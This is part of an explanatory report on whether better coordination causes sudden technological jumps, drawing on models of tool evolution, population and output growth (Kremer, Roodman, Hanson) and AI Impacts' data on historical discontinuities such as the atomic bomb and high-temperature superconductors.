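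The big push is limited as an account of technological jumps because its firms already know how to build factories. When the economy tips, output and the use of machinery rise suddenly, but nobody has invented anything. The model could apply to invention if the investment were research. For example, a laboratory might gain from sharing its data only if most others did the same. Scientists could then keep their data secret for a long time and switch to sharing it quickly. That would abruptly change the pace of discovery, though individual discoveries might not be larger.

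### Inventions that speed up or preserve other inventions

Stone tools changed little for very long periods, with bursts of new types in between. Archaeologists have often attributed the bursts to changes in climate or the human brain. *Evolution in leaps* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2015) presents a model in which invention itself can produce either bursts or exponential growth. In the model, rare "lucky leaps" make other tools useful, as the first bow did for arrows and quivers, and people can also combine leaps. Creanza said that such explosions could arise from culture itself "as long as some innovations are dependent on others" (*Biologists trace how human innovation impacts tool evolution*, 2015).

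In the model, people can also forget how to make tools. If the population doubles, it makes leaps twice as often, and each tool is half as likely to disappear because more people know how to make it. The population can therefore hold four times as many leaps and related tools, and up to 16 times as many combinations. If conditions stay fixed, losses eventually balance inventions and the number of tools levels off.

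*Game-Changing Innovations* (Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman, 2016) then adds inventions that change the population size or the rate at which people forget techniques. Some increase the food supply, which raises the population by 20% to 60%. Others, such as writing, cut the rate of forgetting by 10% to 50%. Leaving combinations aside, either a 40% rise in population or a halving of the rate of forgetting would roughly double the number of tools. After such an invention, the number of tools climbs quickly to a new plateau.

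These two kinds of game-changing invention support different explanations. Inventions that increase the food supply lead to growth by the same mechanism as the population model. Writing instead improves how well people share and keep what they know, without increasing the population.

Whether growth looks like a jump depends partly on luck. Kolodny and colleagues ran the food version twice with the same settings. In one run, the important inventions came far apart and the record looked like a staircase. In the other, they came close together, the population never reached a plateau, and growth looked much smoother. They also warn that a patchy archaeological record can make gradual change look sudden.

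The same researchers tested the effect of contact on its own in *Greater than the sum of its parts* (Creanza, Kolodny and Feldman, 2017). In their model, a person who moves between two groups takes the place of someone who has died, so neither group grows. A single population of 50 people held about 40,000 tools, while the same 50 people split into two isolated groups held about 8,000. When someone crossed between the groups very occasionally, each arrival set off a burst of combinations, which the group gradually forgot. With more frequent visits, the stock of tools stayed at a higher level. When visits came more than once per time step, the bursts disappeared and the stock remained large and fairly stable.

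The model complicates the idea that coordination causes jumps, because its bursts come from the first contacts between people who have built up different knowledge in isolation. Once contact is routine, further gains in coordination raise the level of technology without producing bursts, unless some of the new combinations of knowledge also increase the food supply and with it the population.

The size of the bursts depends on the generous assumptions that a traveller carries all of a group's core technology, that people test every combination at once, and that every combination works. With Weitzman's limit on testing, contact would produce a queue of untested ideas instead of a burst. Creanza and colleagues also leave the direction of cause open in the case that interests them most, the Upper Palaeolithic, which began about 45,000 to 50,000 years ago. People regularly moved stone and artefacts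 over more than 100 kilometres in that period, but only sporadically before it. Wider contact may have caused the period's new tools, or the new tools may have allowed people to travel further.

*A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (Vidiella, Carrignon and colleagues, 2022) derives both patterns from the way people copy one another. In this theory, the pattern depends on how easily people can see which option is better (transparency) and how strongly they prefer popular options. If popularity dominates, people may stay with an inferior tool for a long time and then switch together. An archaeologist would find a sudden change in the tools people used, even if someone had invented the better tool long before.

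### Records that connect people who never meet

A thousand people who all deal with one another directly need about half a million links. If they all read and add to one shared record instead, they need only a thousand. Heylighen calls cooperation through a shared environment stigmergy, a term biologists first used for termites. For example, an animal that pushes through tall grass leaves a faint track. Others follow it because walking there is easier, and they wear it into a path without any of them needing to know that the others exist.

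He distinguishes two forms of stigmergy. Quantitative stigmergy ranks what already exists, as when ants strengthen a scent trail to food or Google orders web pages by the links to them. Qualitative stigmergy changes the shared environment so that something new becomes possible, as when one wasp adds a cell to a nest and another builds on it. Ranking spreads good techniques, but only qualitative stigmergy adds new ones.

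A shared record could push a society past the connection threshold quickly. If 30% of inventors begin to use the same archive, they immediately form a connected group, even if few of them know each other. The archive's growth can also be self-reinforcing, because a larger archive is more useful and attracts more contributors.

Limited attention weakens the case that shared records produce sudden jumps. A reader can follow only so many entries, so the number of useful connections grows far more slowly than the number of possible ones. Ranking helps people find good material, but it can also direct everyone to the same material. Heylighen estimated that long-distance communication became about 100 billion times faster in 200 years. Invention has plainly not sped up by nearly that much, so message speed cannot have been the main limit on it for most of that time. Heylighen expected progress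 to accelerate, with ups and downs, and offered no evidence that shared records cause sudden jumps.

### A test on past societies

If coordination has thresholds, historical societies should show signs of them. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) looks for these signs in Seshat, a database of past societies. The sample has 414 observations, usually a century apart, of 285 polities in 30 regions. The polities range from villages to empires, and the observations run from the Neolithic to just before each region industrialised.

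They used nine measures of a society, including its population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money, and combined correlated measures statistically into a few overall scores. The first score, roughly general complexity, accounts for 77% of the variation. The second accounts for only 6%. It is high for societies whose writing, texts and money are advanced for their level of complexity, and low for those with large territories and populations instead.

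Shin and colleagues then plotted the average second score against the first. The average falls, rises and falls again, which they interpret as three stages. Societies first grow mainly in size, up to a "Scale Threshold". They then mainly improve their writing, money and records. Once these are good enough, at an "Information Threshold", societies again grow mainly in size. The Kansai region of Japan passed the Information Threshold between AD 400 and 500. By 600 it had a national treasury, a formal law code, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on those of China.

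The evidence supports the claim that weak record-keeping can limit the size of a state, but it is much weaker evidence of sharp thresholds. Shin and colleagues identified the turning points by eye, and they describe these points as porous and the database as still quite small. Some averages are based on as few as 12 observations. They also found that a division of societies into two clusters was probably a statistical artefact, and they accept that the late convergence may only mean that the measures had reached their maximum. Their method can produce curved patterns like these simply because some measures level off earlier than others.

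The Americas fit this pattern badly. Of the six American regions in the sample, only Cuzco under the Inca crossed the Information Threshold, and it did so with a very low score for information processing. The Inca kept records on knotted cords and had no writing in the usual sense. Shin and colleagues suggest that most American societies stayed small because they lacked animals that could carry people or heavy loads, and so never needed elaborate records. The sample does not include the Maya, the Aztecs or Teotihuacan, which would have been the most informative cases.

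Researchers also disagree about the causes of social complexity more generally. *Scaling human sociopolitical complexity* considers the information-processing account alongside work that emphasises environmental risk and population pressure, and concludes that no single factor can explain how societies became complex. In the Seshat data, societies grow in size before their records improve, which also gives some support to the population explanation.

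None of this measures invention directly. Writing and money are technologies, but societies often borrowed them, as Kansai did, and the database doesn't record how quickly people invented anything else.

### Jumps in technology and jumps in use

Two of the mechanisms can produce a jump in technology itself. One is a project that is worthless until every part works, and the other is a discovery that makes a cluster of earlier ones usable. Better coordination can make either happen sooner, but so can more money. First contact between isolated groups can suddenly increase the number of techniques, but each new technique may be a small advance.

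The connection threshold and shared records make breakthroughs more frequent, perhaps within a few decades, but not larger. Becker and Murphy's model gives steady gains unless the project is indivisible. The big push and the copying of popular tools can suddenly change output or what people use, even when the technology is old. A graph of factory production or excavated tools could show these changes as leaps, while a record of the best performance achieved would show nothing unusual.

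## Can population and economic output explain the long record of growth on their own?

World population took more than a thousand years to double after AD 1, and less than 40 years to double after 1950. The population and output models explain this acceleration with a loop: new techniques support more people and a richer economy, which then produce more new techniques. If the loop accounts for the whole record, little is left for better coordination to explain.

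### A population curve with an end date

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a curve to them:

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until the date when the formula gives an infinite population. Von Foerster and colleagues estimated that date as 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years. Because the exponent is close to 1, the curve is almost the same as in the pairwise model of invention. The population estimates typically lay within 7% of the curve. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

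Von Foerster and colleagues meant the exact day as a joke, but they proposed the mechanism seriously. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so their population grows more slowly as it gets larger. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people can instead communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population resembles one player in a game against nature. Extra members then make the coalition more effective. The population account therefore began as an argument about cooperation, although they measured only the number of people.

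Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway between the paper and its end date, population was still slightly ahead of the curve. But the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968. It has since halved, whereas the curve required more than 12% by 2019. The formula gives about 205 billion people for 1 January 2026, when the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

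No human population could have followed the curve to the end, because there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Population growth slowed long before reaching that limit because families chose to have fewer children. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, attributes the slowdown to the feedback between population and technology. While technology improved slowly, population kept pace and absorbed nearly all the gains. Once technology improved faster than population could respond, income per person rose, and people have fewer children at high incomes.

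### Kremer's loop, step by step

Kremer starts with an economy in which output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^α

Here α is less than 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per head is therefore A p^(α−1), which falls as population rises. Kremer then assumes, following Malthus, that population grows until income per head is back at a subsistence level ȳ. That fixes the number of people a given technology can support:

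p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, doubling A allows eight times as many people.

The other half of the loop is invention. Each person has the same small chance of a useful idea, however many others there are, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. The growth rate of technology is then g × p, where g is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

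growth rate of population = [g/(1−α)] × p

In the simple model, a population twice as large grows twice as fast. Kremer checked this against estimates going back a million years. The last column below, calculated from his figures, divides the growth rate by the population. If the model were exactly right, this ratio would be the same in every row.

| From | Population (millions) | Growth per year | Growth per year for each billion people |
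|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 BC | 1 | 0.0004% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% | 9.9% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% | 0.3% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.7% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 0.4% |

From AD 1000 to 1960, the model fits very well, apart from the centuries of plague and war that the table leaves out. Population grew elevenfold and its growth rate rose almost as much, so one constant fits the whole period. Before AD 1000, the constant varies by a factor of 30.

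### Regions cut off by the rising sea

World population totals provide only one history to study, so Kremer compared regions that lost contact when the last ice age ended and the sea covered the land bridges between them. Techniques could not spread between these regions for roughly 10,000 years. If larger populations invent more, the regions that started with more people should have ended up with better technology and denser settlement.

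When European ships reconnected the regions, the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and then Tasmania, whose small toolkit is a famous case. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* treats the regions' separation as a natural experiment, which provides much better evidence than the world growth curve. A theory in which technology advances at the same pace everywhere, whatever the population, cannot explain the ranking.

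The sample is tiny, though, and the regions differed in more than population. The Old World had more plants and animals suited to farming, and a huge belt of land with similar climates across which crops could spread. It also had far more people within reach of one another. Rising seas cut off contact between regions, but contact within each region still varied, so the effect of a large population can't be separated from the effect of a large network. The test shows that population size matters when outside contact is absent, but not whether it matters because there are more inventors or because more inventors can learn from each other.

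### A model of world output with luck in it

Roodman replaced population with the value of world output, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a war in one century affects growth in the next. In his account for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk among other causes, he explains why higher output should lead to further increases in output.

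Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to reinvest, each input grows by 4 units in the next generation, from 2 to 6, and output reaches 36. Another generation takes output to 1,764, so it has multiplied by 4, then 9, then 49.

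Standard growth models avoid this explosion by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of how rich a society is. Roodman argues that once investment can also improve technology, accelerating growth follows from fairly ordinary economics.

Roodman fitted the model to estimates of economic output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and simulated 10,000 alternative histories. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In simulations starting from 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side. Roodman reads this as a sign that growth is unstable, and doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy could exhaust, the explosion turned into a collapse.

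The timing of the takeoff depends heavily on chance in these simulations. Among 20 sample histories, one takes off before 3000 BC, while others have still not taken off by AD 5000. Under this model, chance could easily explain why the takeoff came in the 18th century rather than the 8th, without any special cause.

The model fits the whole record well but predicts some periods poorly. For each date, Roodman refitted it using only earlier data and compared its predictions with actual output. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if the errors were random noise. All four results since 1990 were low in the predicted range. Growth in the 19th century was faster than the earlier record implied, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. Roodman concludes that the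 19th century did break with the past and that his model can't fully accommodate the Industrial Revolution. Something besides the level of output changed, but the model can't be used to tell whether it was coordination, coal, law or something else.

### The same record as a series of steps

Hanson fitted three growth modes to the record, and the break that Roodman's model fails to fit is the main feature of his account. World output doubled about 9 times in the hunting mode and 7.5 times in the farming mode. Each transition took less time than one doubling of output under the previous mode, so people living then would have had little warning.

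Output grew about 180-fold during the farming mode, but in Hanson's model the growth rate hardly rose over that period. This contradicts the central point of the population model. If growth depended smoothly on the number of people or the size of the economy, it should have sped up greatly.

The step model also gives a forecast, though a very weak one. The industrial mode has lasted about 10 doublings so far. That makes two transitions in roughly 26 doublings, or about an 8% chance of a new one per doubling. At the current pace of about 20 years per doubling, the chance of a new mode would be about 14% within 40 years and would reach 50% after around 180 years. Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion. The two forecasts use nearly the same data and differ mainly in the shape of the curve they assume.

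The step model also has problems. A sum of three exponentials has about eight adjustable parameters, and a more flexible curve will fit better even if it is wrong. In Hanson's version with gradual transitions, the industrial mode eventually grows at about 12% a year. No leading economy has ever sustained that rate, and world growth is nearer 3%. There is also no accepted theory of why steps should occur. New ways of organising people could cause them, which would fit the coordination hypothesis, but new sources of food and energy are just as plausible.

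### How much can the early data support?

All of these curves depend on guesses about people who left no records. The population figures that most researchers use come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who half-jokingly admitted to occasionally pulling numbers "out of the sky." For AD 1, Kremer's table lists 170 million people, while von Foerster's curve gives about 95 million.

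Even if the estimates are right, they offer little support for continuous acceleration before modern times. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, population grew 24-fold, yet the growth rate was slightly lower at the end than at the start. A power-law regression of the growth rate on population, using data up to 1700, gives an exponent between −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of 0 means exponential growth, and Kremer's model requires 1. Much of the hyperbola's apparent success therefore comes from the last few centuries, which could also be described as a single transition from slow to fast growth.

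Archaeological evidence also hints at steps. Researchers use the number of surviving radiocarbon dates as a rough indicator of past population, and in several regions the counts suggest a separate population surge when intensive farming began. The indicator is disputed, and the reasoning may be circular if archaeologists use the surge itself to date the start of intensive farming.

Roodman has two good answers to the sceptics. First, an exponent of exactly 1 is the wrong test, because growth accelerates towards a singularity whenever the exponent is above zero. His own estimate for output is only about 0.55. Second, a fair comparison of fits requires an explicit model of the errors, which advocates of steps have rarely supplied.

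Simple arithmetic also supports some kind of acceleration in growth. Population grew about 3.6-fold between AD 1 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown about 1,800-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, which would mean fewer than 100,000 people on Earth in 10,000 BC. The usual estimate is 4 million, and although the early figures are poor, they are probably not wrong by a factor of 40.

Growth almost certainly sped up between the end of the ice age and 1700. It could have done so gradually, as the hyperbola implies, or mostly in one step when farming spread. The data are too coarse to show which. The difference matters because a smooth hyperbola would count against the claim that history contains jumps at all.

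### Why Britain, and why steady growth since?

In 1700 Britain had about 8.6 million people, around 1.4% of the world's population. China and India each had more than ten times as many. If more people mean more ideas, the Industrial Revolution should have begun in Asia.

Kremer replies that his model applies to groups of people who share technology, however slowly it spreads between them. His example is Belgium, which is far richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) despite having fewer people. Belgians have the skills and institutions to use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere. On this reading, the population of the connected world determines roughly when a takeoff happens, while other factors determine where it happens.

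He also allows research productivity to rise with income, so a crowded, poor country could produce fewer ideas than a smaller, richer one. But if land earns a third of output, extra people reduce the total number of ideas only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income. Over thousands of years this adjustment changes little in the model, because population growth keeps income per head near subsistence.

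These replies are reasonable, but they concede a lot. Kremer accepts that economic and political institutions may be the main reason research output differs between countries or over short periods. The century or two in which Britain pulled ahead is a short period by his standards, so his model is of little help in settling what caused industrialisation there. The Belgian example also depends on contact. If the relevant population is everyone who can learn from one another, a country can increase it by opening a trade route, without any extra births.

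Modern growth is the other hard case because it has been so steady. Income per head in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for about 150 years. World population is roughly six times what it was in 1875, so in the simple model technology should now be advancing six times as fast.

Here the population account has a much better answer. Kremer uses a simple form of the Jones equation given earlier, in which ideas become harder to find as technology advances:

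growth rate of technology = g × p / A^(1−φ)

When φ is 1, this reduces to the simple model. When φ is below 1, a rising A slows growth, and the growth rate can stay constant only if the numerator and denominator of the fraction grow at the same rate. Steady growth then equals n/(1−φ), where n is the population growth rate. If population grows at 1% a year and φ is one half, technology improves by 2% a year indefinitely.

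The same equation still makes growth accelerate in the Malthusian past. If φ is 0 and land earns a third of output, the growth rate of population rises with p^(2/3) instead of with p, which is slower than Kremer's original curve but still hyperbolic. The equation therefore gives accelerating growth while technology determines population, and steady growth once higher incomes no longer lead people to have more children. This is the strongest version of the population account, and no model of coordination yet covers both periods with so few assumptions.

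Technology has advanced enormously since 1950 without its growth rate rising, which is also a problem for any theory in which knowledge alone drives growth. For this reason, Kremer rejected a model in which technology grows faster as its own level rises, regardless of population. The pairwise model of invention fails in the same way unless something limits how many combinations people can test.

### Output as a late measure

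Even a perfect fit between output and past growth would not prove that output drives technology. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that faster economic growth is mostly an effect of new technology, often a delayed one. A technology has to become cheap, reach many firms and get past regulators before it changes total output. Kokotajlo compares using output to predict advances in AI with using global temperature to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

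His historical example is European expansion. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. Yet on Roodman's graph, world output in 1700 still seems to be on its ancient trend, and growth picks up strongly only around 1850, so someone watching world output would have missed this transformation.

The best reply came in the discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, where a commenter looked at countries instead of the world. Population is a fair substitute for output in this period, and its growth had already changed:

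| Annual population growth | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Even growth of 0.14% a year is fast by older standards. If population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied about 4,000-fold. Kokotajlo accepted that the output of the most advanced country is a better guide than the world total, and that his example supported his argument less than he had thought. He still maintained that the decisive changes had happened by the time the acceleration was unmistakable.

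The exchange weakens the idea that output is useless as a measure, but it doesn't settle whether higher output causes new technology or results from it. New ships and crops raised output, and higher output later paid for more ships and more research. A rise in output can be a delayed effect of one technology and also help fund the next, including through research that AI systems carry out. A rise before a breakthrough is therefore better evidence for the output explanation than a rise after it, but estimates spaced a century apart often can't show which came first.

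### Three causes that rose together

The long series agree partly because they draw on the same population data. DeLong (1998) built his estimates of world output on Kremer's population figures. For the centuries without income data, he inferred income per head from population growth, using a relationship observed between about 1850 and 1950. Hanson's growth modes are based on DeLong's series. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces the main alternative, by the economic historian Angus Maddison, to the same 1978 atlas that Kremer used, for all dates before 1500.

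Before about 1800, output and population are almost the same variable. Most people lived near subsistence, so researchers estimate output by multiplying population by a nearly constant income per person. Roodman's first output figure, $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each. Because output is calculated from population in this way, researchers cannot use a statistical test to determine whether people or production drove growth.

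Contact between people raises a similar difficulty. Suppose the growth rate of technology depends on both population p and the level of contact C:

growth rate of technology = g × p^a × C^b

If contact increases with population, so that C is proportional to p^s, the growth rate is proportional to p^(a + bs). A long series can at best reveal the sum a + bs. A sum of 0.6 could come entirely from headcount (a = 0.6, b = 0) or entirely from contact (a = 0, b = 0.6, s = 1). Both cases give the same curve and the same date for a singularity, so better estimates of ancient population would not help to distinguish them.

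Kremer himself allows for this possibility, citing Simon Kuznets's argument that people in cities invent more per head because they have closer intellectual contact and can specialise more. Adding that effect to the model makes the curve steeper without changing the data needed to fit it, so a good deal of the apparent effect of population may come from coordination.

After 1800, population and economic output began to diverge. Income per head rose, and after the 1960s population growth slowed much more than output growth did. But schooling, cheap printing, railways and the telegraph spread in the same two centuries, so contact between people rose along with wealth.

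## How often has technology jumped, and how were the jumps organised?

Records of individual technologies avoid some of the problems with estimates of world output. The length of the longest bridge, for example, doesn't depend on rough estimates of incomes in AD 1, and a sudden improvement shows up in the year it happens. AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 such records (37 in one summary). They cover about 21 areas of technology and range from the height of pyramids to the strength of chess programs.

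### How the search worked

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, using questions on Facebook and Quora, a public bounty, and image searches for graphs with an abrupt rise. Its researchers then chose measures with usable historical data, decided whether past progress looked linear or exponential, and compared each new record with the trend up to that date.

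Superconductors provide a simple example. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature, so progress means finding materials that work at higher temperatures. The figures in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lead to a jump of 140 years:

1. The first known superconductor, mercury, worked up to about 4 K (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911. By 1986 the record was 35 K. That is a gain of about 31 K in 75 years, or 0.41 K a year.
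2. In 1987 a new material worked up to 93 K, a gain of 58 K.
3. At 0.41 K a year, a gain of 58 K would have taken 141 years.
4. One year had passed since the last record, which leaves a discontinuity of 140 years.

This passes the 100-year mark for a "large" discontinuity, but only because the researchers treated the trend as linear. If they had assumed the record rose by a constant percentage each year, the same discovery would have been about 33 years ahead of the trend.

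*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) identified 88 discontinuities of more than ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-established trend. Those 14 came from ten events. Whether a discontinuity is robust is a researcher's judgement. Grace expects the data to contain many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three events.

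Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. A tenfold improvement equals about 330 years of progress if a measure normally doubles every century, but less than seven years if it doubles every two years.

### Ten events worth more than a century each

The events, measures and sizes in this table come from AI Impacts. The last two columns are rough judgements made for this report, and most of the headcounts are order-of-magnitude estimates.

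| Event | Measure | Jump in years | People and organisation | Scarce input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 | Probably thousands, under a royal state | Labour and coordination |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 | One designer, about 2,000 shipyard workers | Money |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Message speed | about 2,100 | Hundreds, in a private company with naval ships | Knowledge |
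| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Message speed | about 1,300 | Hundreds, under the same promoter | Money |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | about 230 | Perhaps hundreds, in an arms firm and the German military | Money (a willing buyer) |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | about 350 | Two flyers and a small company team | Knowledge |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | about 130 | Probably a thousand or more, under a public authority | Money, helped by coordination |
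| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Energy per weight | about 7,000 | About 130,000 at the peak, under the US Army | Knowledge until 1939, then money and coordination |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 | Probably tens of thousands, under the Soviet state | Money and coordination |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | 140 | About ten, in two university groups | Knowledge |

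The last column lists coordination four times, always alongside money or paid labour. None of the ten events shows what better organisation would have achieved with the same budget.

The George Washington Bridge comes closest to a jump that followed a change in organisation. In 1921 New York and New Jersey set up a joint port authority, which soon formed its own bridge division, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Othmar Ammann's George Washington Bridge, NYC*. In 1931 the authority opened a bridge with a span nearly twice the previous record. But the growing number of cars had also created demand for the bridge and the tolls to support it. The American Society of Civil Engineers' page *George Washington Bridge* adds that a more flexible design saved nearly $10 million. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in bridge span length* (2020) notes that the sizes of the jumps in this record depend on the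 choice of trend.

In two other cases, gradual improvement crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles per hour. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aircraft then became faster every year without affecting the Atlantic record, because none could fly far enough. When a converted bomber made the crossing in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. The missile's jump was even harder to avoid, since an unpowered projectile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Grace notes that someone watching the trend in rockets could have predicted this jump.

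Individual enthusiasm and changes in demand explain several of the other jumps. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay an Atlantic cable, and may have made it happen years earlier. The *Great Eastern* seems to have existed mainly because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it. The Paris Gun may have been feasible for some time before Germany wanted a weapon to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away.

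The ten events are also less independent than they look. Four of them concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern* laid the second cable.

The dates of these jumps don't fit the coordination hypothesis well. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900 (including those worth less than a century of progress) had happened by 1960, even though scientists after 1960 were far more numerous and could reach one another far more easily. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because faster trends make large discontinuities harder to record.

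### The atomic bomb

Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. The atomic bombs of 1945 were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT for their weight.

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak in 1944. Most built or ran the factories that made enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and plutonium at Hanford, Washington. A few thousand designed the bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The managers pursued several ways of enriching uranium at once because they didn't know which would work. When tests in 1944 showed that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simplest type of bomb, Los Alamos quickly reorganised around another design. Secrecy kept most of the workforce from knowing what they were making, so the project was coordinated more by central direction than by open exchange.

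AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the cost of developing the first nuclear weapons at $20 billion to $26 billion in 2014 dollars, about 90% of it for factories and nuclear material. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* compares the spending to roughly 1% of American output in 1943, spread over a few years.

A lack of knowledge held back the atomic bomb at first. AI Impacts points out in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that even physicists generally thought the bomb impossible a few years before it was built, so nobody had considered the investment and turned it down. After 1939, scientists in Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and Japan knew about fission, but none of those countries had its own bomb by 1945. The United States had both more money and a huge organisation to spend it, and either could explain its lead. A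 commenter on *observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an online discussion, argues that people attribute the bomb's suddenness too much to the physics and too little to the scaling up of uranium and plutonium production.

Organisation and money could change when the first bomb arrived, but they had almost no effect on the size of the jump, which came from the gap between nuclear and chemical energy. If the bomb had arrived in 1965, with chemical explosives no better than in 1942, its lead over the trend would have shrunk by only 20 years out of about 7,000.

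Nuclear weapons also didn't make explosions obviously cheaper. AI Impacts estimates that each extra bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920. Dividing the project's full cost among the first nine bombs raises the figure to $111,000 per ton. The comparison favours TNT, because its figure leaves out casings and other parts. A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimated that by 1950 nuclear weapons cost about a tenth as much as firebombing per person killed.

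### High-temperature superconductors

The standard theory of superconductivity, published in 1957, seemed to rule it out above about 30 K. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, two physicists at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, tried ceramics, an unpromising choice because most ceramics don't conduct electricity. In 1986 they reported one that began to superconduct at around 35 K. They won a Nobel Prize the next year, but AI Impacts estimates that their discovery was only 26 years ahead of the trend.

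Other researchers made the large jump within months. Paul Chu's group at the University of Houston found that squeezing the new ceramic raised its temperature limit. Working with Maw-Kuen Wu's group in Alabama, they tried to get the same effect without outside pressure by replacing lanthanum with yttrium, which has smaller atoms. In early 1987 they measured a limit of 93 K in the new compound. Nine people signed the paper reporting the result.

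Nobody directed this work as a whole, and it cost very little compared with the Manhattan Project. Researchers coordinated by publishing quickly, which let strangers on another continent improve a recipe within a year. If IBM had kept the first material secret, the second might have come much later. But the second material's temperature limit is a property of the compound, so here too coordination could change when the discovery was made but not how large the jump was.

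A far larger and better-connected community then took up the search. In March 1987 about 2,000 physicists attended a meeting in New York on the new materials. The record rose to about 125 K in 1988 and 133 K in 1993. According to Sabine's Newsletter, the record at normal pressure then stood until a group in Texas reached 151 K. The larger community took nearly four decades to raise the record by 58 K, the same amount that nine people had added in one step.

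### Coordinated programmes that brought no jump

The bomb and the missile came from large, well-organised programmes. These two cases don't establish that such programmes tend to produce jumps, because a list of jumps leaves out the large programmes that produced none.

Controlled fusion is an obvious comparison, since physicists understood the basic reaction before they discovered fission. Governments have funded fusion power since the 1950s, and the machines improved steadily from the 1970s to the 1990s. In 2006 the European Union, the United States, China and four other partners agreed to build ITER, a giant experimental reactor in France, and planned to switch it on in 2016. In 2024 the project moved the start of research to 2034. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at fuel pellets, was due by 2012 to get more energy out of a pellet than the lasers delivered.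 It succeeded in December 2022.

The American "war on cancer" began with the National Cancer Act of 1971, and some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976. The age-adjusted cancer death rate rose until 1991 and has since fallen gradually by about a third. Much of the money went to scientists who chose their own projects, so the programme is a better test of funding than of coordination.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was closer to a test of coordination. In 1982 the trade ministry brought researchers from competing electronics firms into one institute, with a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. The project spent about $400 million, far less than the Manhattan Project. Its researchers built working parallel computers, but cheaper general-purpose machines were improving quickly, and the project never achieved the planned leap in machine reasoning.

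These programmes lacked some of the knowledge they needed. The Manhattan Project also faced unsolved problems, but by December 1942 its physicists had a working chain reaction, and much of the remaining work was making enough material. Fusion researchers kept discovering new ways that hot gas could escape. Money and coordination seem to work best when people already know roughly which steps a project needs.

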